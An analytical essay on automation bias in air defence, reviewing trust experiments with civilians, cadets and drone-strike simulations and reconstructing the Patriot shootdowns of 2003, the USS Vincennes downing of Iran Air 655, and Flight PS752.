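Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's finding that people make more errors of this kind with automation that is consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. One likely reason is that checking very accurate software seldom turns up a mistake. If each check takes 20 seconds and the software gets 1 label in 10 wrong, an operator who checks every label finds a mistake about every three minutes on average. If it gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, finding a mistake takes more than five and a half hours of checking. People who use software of varying accuracy also see regularly that it can fail.

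The more accurate machine can still be safer overall. Take two invented systems:

- The poorer system gets 10 labels in 100 wrong, and its wary operators accept one-fifth of the wrong ones. Two errors get through.
- The better system gets 1 label in 100 wrong, and its trusting operators accept four-fifths of the wrong ones. On average, 0.8 errors get through.

The better system lets fewer errors through, but its operators catch only 20% of its mistakes instead of 80%. Anyone who assumes that operators still catch 80% will overestimate how safe the system and its operators are together.

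Failures also tend to come in clusters. A program can work well for months over familiar ground, giving the crew good reason to stop checking it, and then fail repeatedly when conditions change. The Air Force's missile-recognition program failed in this way when it received images from overhead.

### Testing 9,000 civilians on aircraft

Most of these studies tested pilots, medical staff or students on civilian tasks. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran an experiment closer to air defence with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

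Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. A guide showed them which wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape to look for. They began with five untimed practice rounds, with feedback after each answer. Ten real rounds followed, five easier and then five harder, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the easier rounds, the features were partly hidden, but participants could still work out the answer. In the harder rounds, one feature was completely hidden.

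After each first answer, participants usually received a recommendation and could change their mind. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its recommendation was right or wrong, which made eight conditions. In the ninth, the control condition, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

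Participants changed their answer after 23% of recommendations. This figure includes both right and wrong advice, so it is not an error rate. With other factors held constant, the predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

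A simpler explanation also fits their results: people who had just learned they were bad at the task had good reason to listen to anyone who claimed to be better. The average participant got 2.65 of the 5 practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 2.5. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched after more than 25% of AI recommendations, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

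### Testing cadets at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They recruited them by emailing 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course and offering a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

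The study measured automation bias only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer for themselves. It counted switching to the AI's wrong answer as automation bias and failing to switch to its right answer as algorithm aversion, a term that normally means rejecting reliable advice from a machine.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
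| Number of rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch to the AI's right answer | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Predicted chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row comes from a regression, a statistical model that held constant the participants' age, sex, practice score, background in AI and trust in AI. Its percentages are about twice as high as the raw ones, mainly because it includes only 870 rounds in which the AI was wrong. The raw figures, 9.0% and 3.9%, are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice. The AI was right in roughly half the rounds, which gave participants no wrong advice to follow, so including those rounds about halves the rates.

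The 18.2% and 8.3% figures are the better measures of how well people catch a machine's mistakes, but they are probably still too low. Some participants must have misidentified the aircraft at first and then received the same wrong answer from the AI. They seem to be counted as having resisted the AI because they didn't change their answer.

The 45% figures are harder to trust. If the AI was right in about half of the civilians' 1,592 rounds, 718 failures to switch would mean that the civilians ignored its right answer about nine times in ten. More likely, the count includes people whose first answer was already right. Kahn and colleagues say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the totals look too large for that. Their finding that people reject right advice far more often than they accept wrong advice is therefore doubtful. The researchers acknowledge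 that a person who doesn't switch may be confident in their first answer.

The gap between cadets and civilians looks more reliable, although it rests on only 20 errors by cadets. Its cause is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and training with AI, but say they can't prove it. The regression gives this explanation little support, because a person's background in AI had no significant effect after controlling for whether they were a cadet or a civilian. Skill could also explain the gap, since cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and civilians 52%. The practice score had no significant effect either, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

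The groups also differed in ways the regression could not fully adjust for. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap hardly matters, because recognizing a wing shape requires no knowledge of technology. That holds for identifying the aircraft, but the experiment also measures attitudes to AI advice, which may well have changed between 2022 and 2025.

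Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in training, while the description made almost no difference to how often civilians switched. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets' behavior was reasonable given what they knew, but the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the "tested" adviser was no more reliable than the other. A cadet who did the same in the field would depend on the judgment of whoever decides that a system has passed its tests.

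The experiment also does not test errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the AI gave no alert. Participants in the control condition could not change their answers, so nobody had the chance to make this kind of error.

### Random advice on whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people followed a machine much more often. Participants flew a simulated drone mission after a reminder that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants answered again and then decided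 whether to fire a missile.

In the first experiment, 135 people worked with a humanlike robot, either in the room or on a screen. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second experiment, 423 people worked online with robots of varying human likeness. They reversed 67.3% of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Decisions to fire or withdraw changed at similar rates.

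The robot's body made little difference. Participants reversed their classifications almost as often for a machine that displayed its answer in a text box (65.1%) as for a talking humanoid (67.9%). Their beliefs about the robot's ability mattered more. Those who thought it more intelligent were more likely to follow it, and in the second experiment participants on average rated the robot better at the task than themselves.

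Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, which is correct in that random advice deserves no trust. But the participants had little chance of discovering that the advice was random, because they never learned which answers were right. If mistakes are independent, someone who is right 72% of the time will agree with an adviser who is right 90% of the time in about 8 trials out of 12. They would agree with the random robot in about 6, and few people would notice the difference. The symbol had also gone from the screen, so participants could check the robot's answer only against their memory, and those who reversed were on average 49% to 50% confident in their first answer. By the accessible-evidence test of Jovchevski and colleagues, many of these reversals were probably reasonable guesses by unsure people.

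Participants in the easier aircraft rounds could check the features against a guide, which may explain part of the difference in results. Comparing 67% with 18% would also exaggerate the gap, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases in which the machine disagreed.

### What these tasks can show about combat

The experiments are good evidence that a machine's advice can lead people to abandon correct answers, especially when they doubt themselves or think highly of the machine. They can't be used to estimate a radar crew's error rate, because Holbrook and colleagues state that their task does not model real military targeting, and a cadet who misidentifies a drawing of an aircraft faces no consequences.

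Real danger might make people more or less likely to accept a machine's wrong classification. Fear and time pressure leave less attention for checking, and in Rosbach's experiment time pressure made the errors worse. But someone about to kill may also check more carefully. Even in Holbrook's simulation, participants were less willing to reverse their initial identification of a target when it was civilian.

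The AI is also wrong unrealistically often, in five of ten rounds, and an army wouldn't keep a weapon system that unreliable. Real operators may work with a machine for months before it makes a serious error, and Lyell and Coiera's finding predicts the most trouble under those conditions. A twelve-minute survey can't reproduce them, so the error rates it measured could be too low for a crew at the end of a long, quiet deployment.

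Experienced personnel would not necessarily do better. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, although the less experienced were more likely to follow them. In a 1998 study by Mosier and others, experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

Paul Lushenko's 2025 experiment in the US military, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that participants trusted AI in theory but held conservative views about how it should be used and overseen. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, participants who received advice from a robot often denied that it could understand right and wrong. One called the system "useful for intel" but did not trust its advice. That attitude offers little protection against a wrong classification, because the operator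 receives the label "hostile" as intelligence rather than moral advice.

All the participants in the aircraft and drone tasks also decided alone. On a warship, a junior operator who doubts a label may have to contradict the software and several colleagues at once. Kahn and colleagues suggest team experiments to find out what happens when standing procedures call for personnel to trust an algorithm more than they should.

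## Two air-defence failures: Patriot in 2003 and USS Vincennes in 1988

Investigators have examined two air-defence failures in enough detail to compare what the machines recorded with what the crews believed. In 2003, software in the American Patriot missile system labelled a British jet as a missile, and the crew accepted the label. In 1988, systems on the cruiser USS Vincennes recorded an Iranian airliner climbing, but the crew reported it was descending to attack.

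### The British Tornado

Shortly before midnight Greenwich time on 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado at 17,938 feet, killing both crew members. The aircraft was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait and had just begun its descent. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the RAF's inquiry.

The battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the Tornado. The display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the crew. An IFF query brought no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

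Patriot's software identifies missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The lack of an IFF reply was also weaker confirmation that the Tornado was a missile than it seemed, because the software had already used it to classify the aircraft as one.

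Coalition aircraft used two IFF codes, the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's ground crew had tested its IFF before engine start and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during its mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The airmen didn't know they needed to follow the procedures for flying home with a failed IFF. If the power failure disabled both modes, loading the Mode 1 codes would not have saved this aircraft, although the inquiry counted their absence as a contributory factor.

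The battery was also isolated. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. The planners who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

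US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British view is more convincing because, although a working transponder would have saved the Tornado, tighter criteria or a short wait probably would have too. The inquiry believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

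Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, notes that writers often cite the Tornado shootdown as an example of automation bias, and that the operators could have overridden the machine. But automation bias requires accessible evidence against the machine's output, and this crew had little. They had a minute to decide, a poor link to headquarters and an IFF result that agreed with the machine's label. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on teaching them to spot false alarms. The inquiry's findings are better evidence that the organization trusted the system too much than that the crew did.

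Accounts also differ on the firing mode. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* states that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person stops it. The Ministry of Defence describes the crew as launching the missile. The crew either approved a wrong shot or failed to stop one, and in both cases they had a minute to decide using the same poor information.

### Automatic mode in a sky full of friendly aircraft

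*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American missile defence system of the early 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where almost any approaching object would be hostile. Patriot works in lower airspace, among friendly aircraft. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance was that crews should not use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against ballistic missiles.

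Hawley believes that success in 1991 made the Army complacent, but some of that success was not real. The US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* describes how Patriots reacted to false targets on 18 January 1991, while wartime reports credited a battery with its first interception of a Scud, an Iraqi ballistic missile. The mistake remained in most reports until after the war. A Patriot exploding near a false target can look like a successful interception to people on the ground, so a false alert can increase their trust in the system.

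The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reports that in 30 days in 2003, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The board gives the ratio as 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile.

Suppose the software detected every missile and mistook only 1 friendly flight in 1,000 for one. It would raise 9 correct alerts and 41 false ones, so only 18% of its alerts would be right. For most alerts to be right, it would have to mistake fewer than about 1 flight in 4,600. In practice, each flight could pass several of the roughly 60 batteries, and the board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions. The ratio of flights to missiles used here counts only ballistic missiles, so it doesn't give the base rate for the anti-radiation missile alert that led to the deaths of the Tornado's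 crew.

The board thought Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war. It also found that Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. But the crews' speed and trust in the system, which led them to kill friendly airmen, also helped them protect soldiers. The board judged eight of the nine interceptions successful and the ninth probably so, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

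Training had narrowed along with the mission. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing acknowledging that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

### The Navy F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted another check before any launch. Hawley explains that batteries kept the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

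On 2 April 2003, U.S. Patriot missiles shot down Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 as he returned to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk from a mission over Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to its command center, which also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The matching reports left the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

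But the two radars may not have made their mistakes independently. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, suggests that two similar radars in the same operating mode can create a false missile track while tracking a single aircraft. If he is right, the second battery may have helped to create the false track that its report seemed to confirm.

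The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command center, then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the director only wanted to prepare. But the software was already in automatic mode and had classified the track as a ballistic missile, so only the standby setting was preventing a launch. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired. The missiles destroyed the jet and killed White. Commanders had given the director the power to stop a launch, but he either didn't know or had forgotten that his order would permit one.

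The Central Command summary quoted in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* fits this account. According to the summary, the center ordered the battery "to launch status", two missiles launched, and soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining that status. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not ending the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought a reprimand was unwarranted and called the board's reasoning hindsight bias. Central Command told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

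It remains unclear whether the false track came from the jet. Central Command found that the operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley thinks that there was nothing where the track appeared, and that the interceptor's seeker found no missile and locked on to the jet, which happened to be nearby.

Riggs (2004), citing unnamed sources in *Blue On Blue*, reports that the crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. The missiles launched before anyone checked. If Hawley is right, the false track might have shown a missile's speed, in which case checking would not have helped.

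Riggs gives one example of a check that apparently worked. About 100 miles farther back, another battery's display showed the second F/A-18 in White's flight as a ballistic missile, and the battery received orders to launch. Its officers had more time, examined the flight data and held fire. This account is anonymous too, and the battalion's data recorders were not working, so nobody can confirm it from recordings.

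Soldiers already knew the software could be wrong. Riggs, a television reporter who had travelled with the battalion, saw false missile tracks on its screens before the invasion and watched its commander demand an explanation from the manufacturer's representative. An internal Army report he cites found that a battery in Jordan had run into the same problem, but nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Crews who knew about the false tracks had reason to doubt an alert but no quick way to tell whether it was false.

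### Iran Air Flight 655, minute by minute

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled trip to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later, Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) explains that the crew of USS Vincennes had good reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of an unusual assault over the 4 July weekend. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and an Iranian patrol aircraft was flying where it could guide an attacker. Iraq had hit another American warship, USS Stark, the year before. Regional directives required crews to label every track from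 Iran "unknown assumed enemy" until they identified it.

The investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the flight from the ship's data tapes. Times are in Greenwich Mean Time and distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | What the ship's systems recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 miles away at 900 feet | Labelled it "unidentified assumed hostile" |
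| 06:49–06:50 | Aircraft 40 miles away, replying in IFF Mode 3 with code 6760; a momentary reading of Mode 2, code 1100 | Began radio warnings; announced an F-14 |
| 06:51 | Aircraft 28 miles away | Told the regional command that an F-14 was approaching; obtained agreement to fire at 20 miles, after a warning |
| 06:52 | Aircraft 20 miles away, climbing through 10,000 feet; no radar signals from it | Captain held fire; more warnings brought no answer |
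| 06:53 | Aircraft 15 to 16 miles away, still climbing | Near the end of this minute, an operator began to report a descent |
| 06:54:05 | Aircraft above 12,000 feet, still climbing | Captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | Missiles hit the aircraft at 13,500 feet, 8 miles away | |

The crew identified the airliner as an F-14 from a military IFF code that it was not sending. Intelligence had told them that Iranian F-14s used code 1100. An operator had set a separate IFF console to receive replies from the area of Bandar Abbas. This setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away, so he had to move it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry signals unusually far, and the console may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main radar system recorded only the Mode 3 code for the airliner. The operator therefore probably attributed a real signal from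 another source to the airliner.

The tactical information coordinator, an operator in the air-defence team, announced over an internal voice circuit that the aircraft was losing height and gaining speed, although his own console would have shown a steady climb. General George Crist, the regional commander, concluded that the coordinator could not have been reading the display. Three others supported the coordinator's report, but the investigators couldn't tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently.

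The captain's chief air-defence adviser passed on the report that the aircraft was descending without checking the altitude on the console directly in front of him. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with these people and considered them reliable. The false report came in the last 20 to 30 seconds before the captain's decision, leaving him almost no time to question it.

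The wrong information then reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares the first statements of Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had announced that the plane was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor. The investigation found that it was climbing at 400 to 475 miles an hour inside the corridor.

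### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

Crowe, who reviewed the investigation's findings for the US Department of Defense, wrote that nobody had ever advertised the ship's Aegis system as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that people still had to make that judgement. The only type the crew entered in the system was F-14. The investigation contradicts some later retellings, which credit Aegis with correctly identifying the aircraft as civilian.

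Aegis correctly recorded the aircraft's height, position, speed and Mode 3 code. These readings were consistent with an airliner but did not prove it was one. Crowe pointed out that an attacker could send a Mode 3 code as camouflage and might prefer to fly in an air corridor. Flight 655 was flying at about 380 knots, and Iranian F-14s on patrol also flew at 350 to 400 knots. An officer who trusted Aegis completely would have known that the aircraft was climbing, but would still have had to work out what it was.

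The captain's large displays couldn't show altitude in real time. The correct altitude appeared on smaller readouts at individual consoles, which the captain usually left to operators better trained to read them.

### Scenario fulfilment

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and believe evidence that fits what one already thinks. In scenario fulfilment, one form of this bias, a person expects a particular sequence of events and reads new data as the next step. The Vincennes crew expected an Iranian fighter to attack, and an attacking fighter might well descend and speed up as it approached. Crist accepted an expert's suggestion that the operator's mind had rejected data that did not fit that expectation.

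Scenario fulfilment can lead to the same mistaken shot as automation bias, but the person favours their own expectation over the machine's output, even when that output is correct. On Vincennes, the operator reported a descent when the display showed a climb, an error that automation bias cannot explain.

The White case is harder to classify. The Patriot crews saw a label that read "missile", and Riggs reports that they had also been briefed to expect heavy missile attacks near Karbala. Because the label matched what they expected, an investigator can't tell whether they fired because of the label or the briefings. The same is partly true of Vincennes, where the crew accepted one momentary F-14 reading from a machine because it matched the intelligence.

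A warning of attack can justifiably raise a crew's estimate of the probability that an aircraft is hostile. But if the crew also lets the warning change how they read the sensor data, they count the same warning twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the warnings justify a 25% chance that an approaching aircraft is an attacker. If a descent towards the ship is nine times as likely from an attacker as from an airliner, seeing one raises the chance to 75%. If a climb is only a third as likely from an attacker, seeing one lowers it to 10%. If a climbing aircraft were wrongly reported as descending, the crew would therefore put the chance of an attacker at 75% instead of 10%.

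Crowe doubted that the false reports changed the outcome. He argued that the aircraft was still low enough to attack the ship, and that without the F-14 label it would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", which the captain had to treat in the same way. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". The captain's earlier behaviour supports Crist's view. He had permission to fire at 20 miles and believed that he faced an F-14, but held off because the aircraft was sending no radar signals. He might have waited again if someone had told him that the aircraft was climbing.

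Crowe also listed the aircraft's course, straight at the ship, among the facts that the captain could not discount. But Vincennes had manoeuvred to within a mile of the airway's centreline, so any airliner on that route would have flown almost directly towards it.

### Stress, displays, the gun battle and the captain

Stress clearly affected the crew. Crist described fatigue, tension and an operator who was yelling his reports by the end. Stress can explain why people made mistakes, but not why the important mistakes all made the aircraft look more dangerous. A purely confused operator might just as easily have reported that it was turning away. The explanation therefore also has to include the crew's expectation of attack. A 1992 thesis on the case, hosted by The Black Vault, turned from stress to organizational factors, which fits the adviser's habit of trusting colleagues over data.

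Display design explains more than early press coverage suggested. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported from leaked findings that the operators had been blamed. But Crowe recommended redesigning the large displays to show vital data, after he and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had found a mock-up hard to follow. The IFF console's fixed listening area helps explain the F-14 error, and the lack of altitude data on the large displays helps explain why the captain didn't catch the false report of a descent. Neither design fault explains why the first operator announced a descent while his own readout showed a climb.

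The gun battle kept the captain busy. A gun jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring another to bear. He kept his display on the boats, which he considered the more immediate threat, and relied on spoken reports about the aircraft. The battle also made a related air attack seem plausible. But the operator who reported the descent was assigned to monitor aircraft. He spoke whenever the voice circuit was free because he feared that others would forget the aircraft.

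The captain's decision to pursue Iranian gunboats may be partly to blame. ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) states that Vincennes was pursuing them in Iranian territorial waters. Crowe held that the Iranians had started the fight and bore principal responsibility for the deaths. If the captain had stayed away from the boats, the crew would probably have had more time and fewer reasons to fear the airliner. But the pursuit doesn't explain the false height reports, and the captain held fire when the airliner was 20 miles away, which doesn't fit well with simple eagerness to shoot.

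Another of the captain's decisions affected the reports more directly. He had moved his best air-defence officer into the adviser's seat beside him, which left an inexperienced officer coordinating the air-defence team. Crist thought this removed a double check on the team's information, although he did not think the captain could reasonably have foreseen it. Crist censured one officer administratively, but Carlucci withdrew the censure on Crowe's advice.

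### Trusting the machine more or less

If the Patriot crew had trusted their software less, they might have waited a little longer, and the Tornado would probably have survived. Less trust in software would not have corrected the height report on Vincennes, because the operator and the adviser had already disregarded the machine's reading or failed to look at it. Distrust can also weaken a defence. After White's death, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive before a crew can get permission. The Iraqis happened to fire no more of them.

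More trust in the machine would have helped on Vincennes if it had led the adviser to read the altitude on his console. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had already acted on the machine's label, and more trust would only have made them surer of it. Even on Vincennes, it would have been poor advice to trust the IFF console, because its reading had started the mistaken belief that the airliner was an F-14.

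The crews needed to know which outputs to believe. A radar's record of an aircraft's height is a measurement, while "anti-radiation missile" is a classification that software computes from measurements and a set of rules. Measurements can also be wrong, as the false tracks in Kuwait showed, but a crew that sees them separately from the label can at least check whether the two agree. On Vincennes, someone other than the operator who was shouting could have made that check with one glance.

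Even this check might have failed in the Tornado case, because the jet's flight path did match the software's criteria. The Patriot crew needed a longer wait, or a good link to a headquarters that knew which aircraft were returning.

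## Unclear orders, lost communications and the duty to verify

A headquarters that knows which aircraft are returning can help a crew only if the crew can reach it. Permission to fire usually comes over the same communications link. When the link fails, the crew loses its best outside source of information about the target and can't ask what its orders allow.

An order is ambiguous if the recipient could reasonably take it to permit something the giver meant to forbid, or the reverse. Sometimes the wording is unclear. "Deal with that track" could mean identify it or destroy it, and the Patriot officer who ordered launchers to "ready" in 2003 probably wanted only to prepare them. Sometimes the authority behind an order is unclear, as when a crew hears "engage" on a shared radio channel and can't tell whether the speaker has the right to give that order or is repeating someone else's words.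 The scope can also be unclear. An order to stop aircraft "approaching the airport tonight" doesn't specify whether it covers an aircraft that will pass ten miles to one side, or whether it still applies at dawn.

Orders can also conflict. A crew may be ordered to let no missile reach the city and also to fire at nothing without approval. It can obey both orders while the radio works, but if the radio fails and a missile seems to be coming, the crew may have to break one.

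A crew that gets no reply to a request to fire can't tell whether headquarters refused, is still deciding, or never received the request. Commanders can remove this ambiguity in advance, for instance by ordering crews to hold fire unless told otherwise.

Commanders also leave some choices open on purpose, because they can't foresee every situation and the people on the spot often see more. For example, an officer might tell a patrol to "stop suspicious vehicles" without saying what it may do if a car fails to slow down. If the officer and the patrol leader, asked separately, both say that the patrol leader decides, the order gives discretion. If the officer says "block the road" and the patrol leader says "shoot the driver", the order is ambiguous. More detailed orders can remove the ambiguity, but they also take away discretion that the patrol may need.

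### Rules of engagement and weapons control

Rules of engagement combine fixed limits with discretion. The American standing rules, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005, let forces defend themselves against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces or others they protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of these.

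A crew can usually observe a hostile act, such as a missile launch, but it has to infer hostile intent from signs such as course, speed and silence on the radio, all of which may have innocent causes. Under the American rules, "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate, so two careful officers can look at the same aircraft and disagree about whether they may fire.

Air-defence commanders narrow this discretion with weapons control orders, which in U.S. Army doctrine are weapons free, weapons tight and weapons hold. The table shows how each applies to the silent aircraft in the invented case, which is in level flight 28 miles from the ship.

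| Order | Rule | Silent aircraft, flying level | Same aircraft, after it fires at the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Fire at anything not positively identified as friendly | The crew may fire | The crew may fire |
| Weapons tight | Fire only at what the crew has positively identified as hostile | The crew must wait for evidence that the aircraft is hostile | The crew may fire |
| Weapons hold | Fire only in self-defence or on a formal order | The crew must wait for an order or signs of an imminent attack | The crew may fire in self-defence |

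The sensor data are the same in every row of the third column. Under weapons free, a missing IFF reply leaves the aircraft open to attack, but under weapons tight someone must also find positive evidence that it is an enemy. Crews may still defend themselves under weapons tight, so an officer who sees hostile intent in the aircraft's silence could fire under any of the three orders.

Read literally, a weapons free order would allow a crew to shoot down an airliner it had recognized, because a neutral airliner isn't "friendly". The law of armed conflict forbids that under any weapons control order. Weapons free is safe only where commanders have good reason to believe that no civilian or friendly aircraft is present. Weapons tight is stricter, but commanders must still define "positive identification". The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a software-generated label and an unanswered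 IFF query. If such a label counts as identification, weapons tight adds little protection against software errors.

### The downing of Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020, an air-defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 a few minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two Iraqi bases used by American forces, and it expected the United States to strike back. Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the airliner.

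The times below come from the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), which takes many of them from Iran's official reports. A team of Canadian officials wrote it using public and classified information.

| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 00:00 | The missile unit arrives west of Tehran |
| About 02:00 | Iran attacks the bases in Iraq |
| 04:54 | According to Iran, the crew moves the launcher 100 metres, misaligns it and puts it on standby |
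| 05:00–05:39 | Four airliners take off from the same airport |
| 05:55 | PS752 receives clearance to start its engines, after a request to the military |
| 06:07 | According to Iran, the unit returns to full operation |
| 06:12 | PS752 takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects the aircraft |
| 06:14:19 | According to Iran, he tries to report it to his coordination centre |
| 06:14:39 | He fires the first missile |
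| 06:14:56 | The missile explodes near the aircraft |
| 06:15:09 | He fires the second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft crashes |

The Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation Factual Report* (2020) explains how the misalignment could have misled the operator. The crew failed to align the system with true north after the move, which shifted the direction of every target by 107 degrees. (Iran's final report, of March 2021, gives 105.) PS752 was southeast of the launcher and flying northwest, but the operator's display showed it west-southwest of him and flying northeast. The airliner, which had just left Tehran's airport, therefore looked like an object approaching the capital from the direction of Iraq. The operator took it for a cruise missile.

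The misalignment didn't affect the readings of the target's height or speed, so the airliner's normal climb was a valuable clue that it wasn't a missile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the false direction made a missile as likely as an airliner, and that a steady climb is 20 times as likely from an airliner taking off as from an attacking cruise missile. Seeing the climb would then cut the chance of a missile from 50% to about 5%. But the Canadian team didn't know how precisely this launcher displayed height, so it couldn't tell how easily the operator would have noticed the climb.

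The operator may have lacked other means of identifying the aircraft. PS752's transponder was working, but the kind of Russian identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment found on SA-15 (Tor-M1) launchers like this one often uses a different frequency band from civilian transponders. Some of these launchers also have a camera that might have shown the airliner's flashing lights in the dark. Iran has not disclosed whether this launcher had either device or whether the operator used it.

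### Twenty seconds without an answer

According to Iran, the operator reported the target 23 seconds after he detected it, but the message never reached the coordination centre. He waited another 20 seconds and fired. The Iranian general Amir Ali Hajizadeh said the operator had 10 seconds to decide, but by Iran's timeline he fired 43 seconds after first detecting the target. That was still very little time. A cruise missile flying at 800 km/h would cross the launcher's 12-kilometre range in under a minute.

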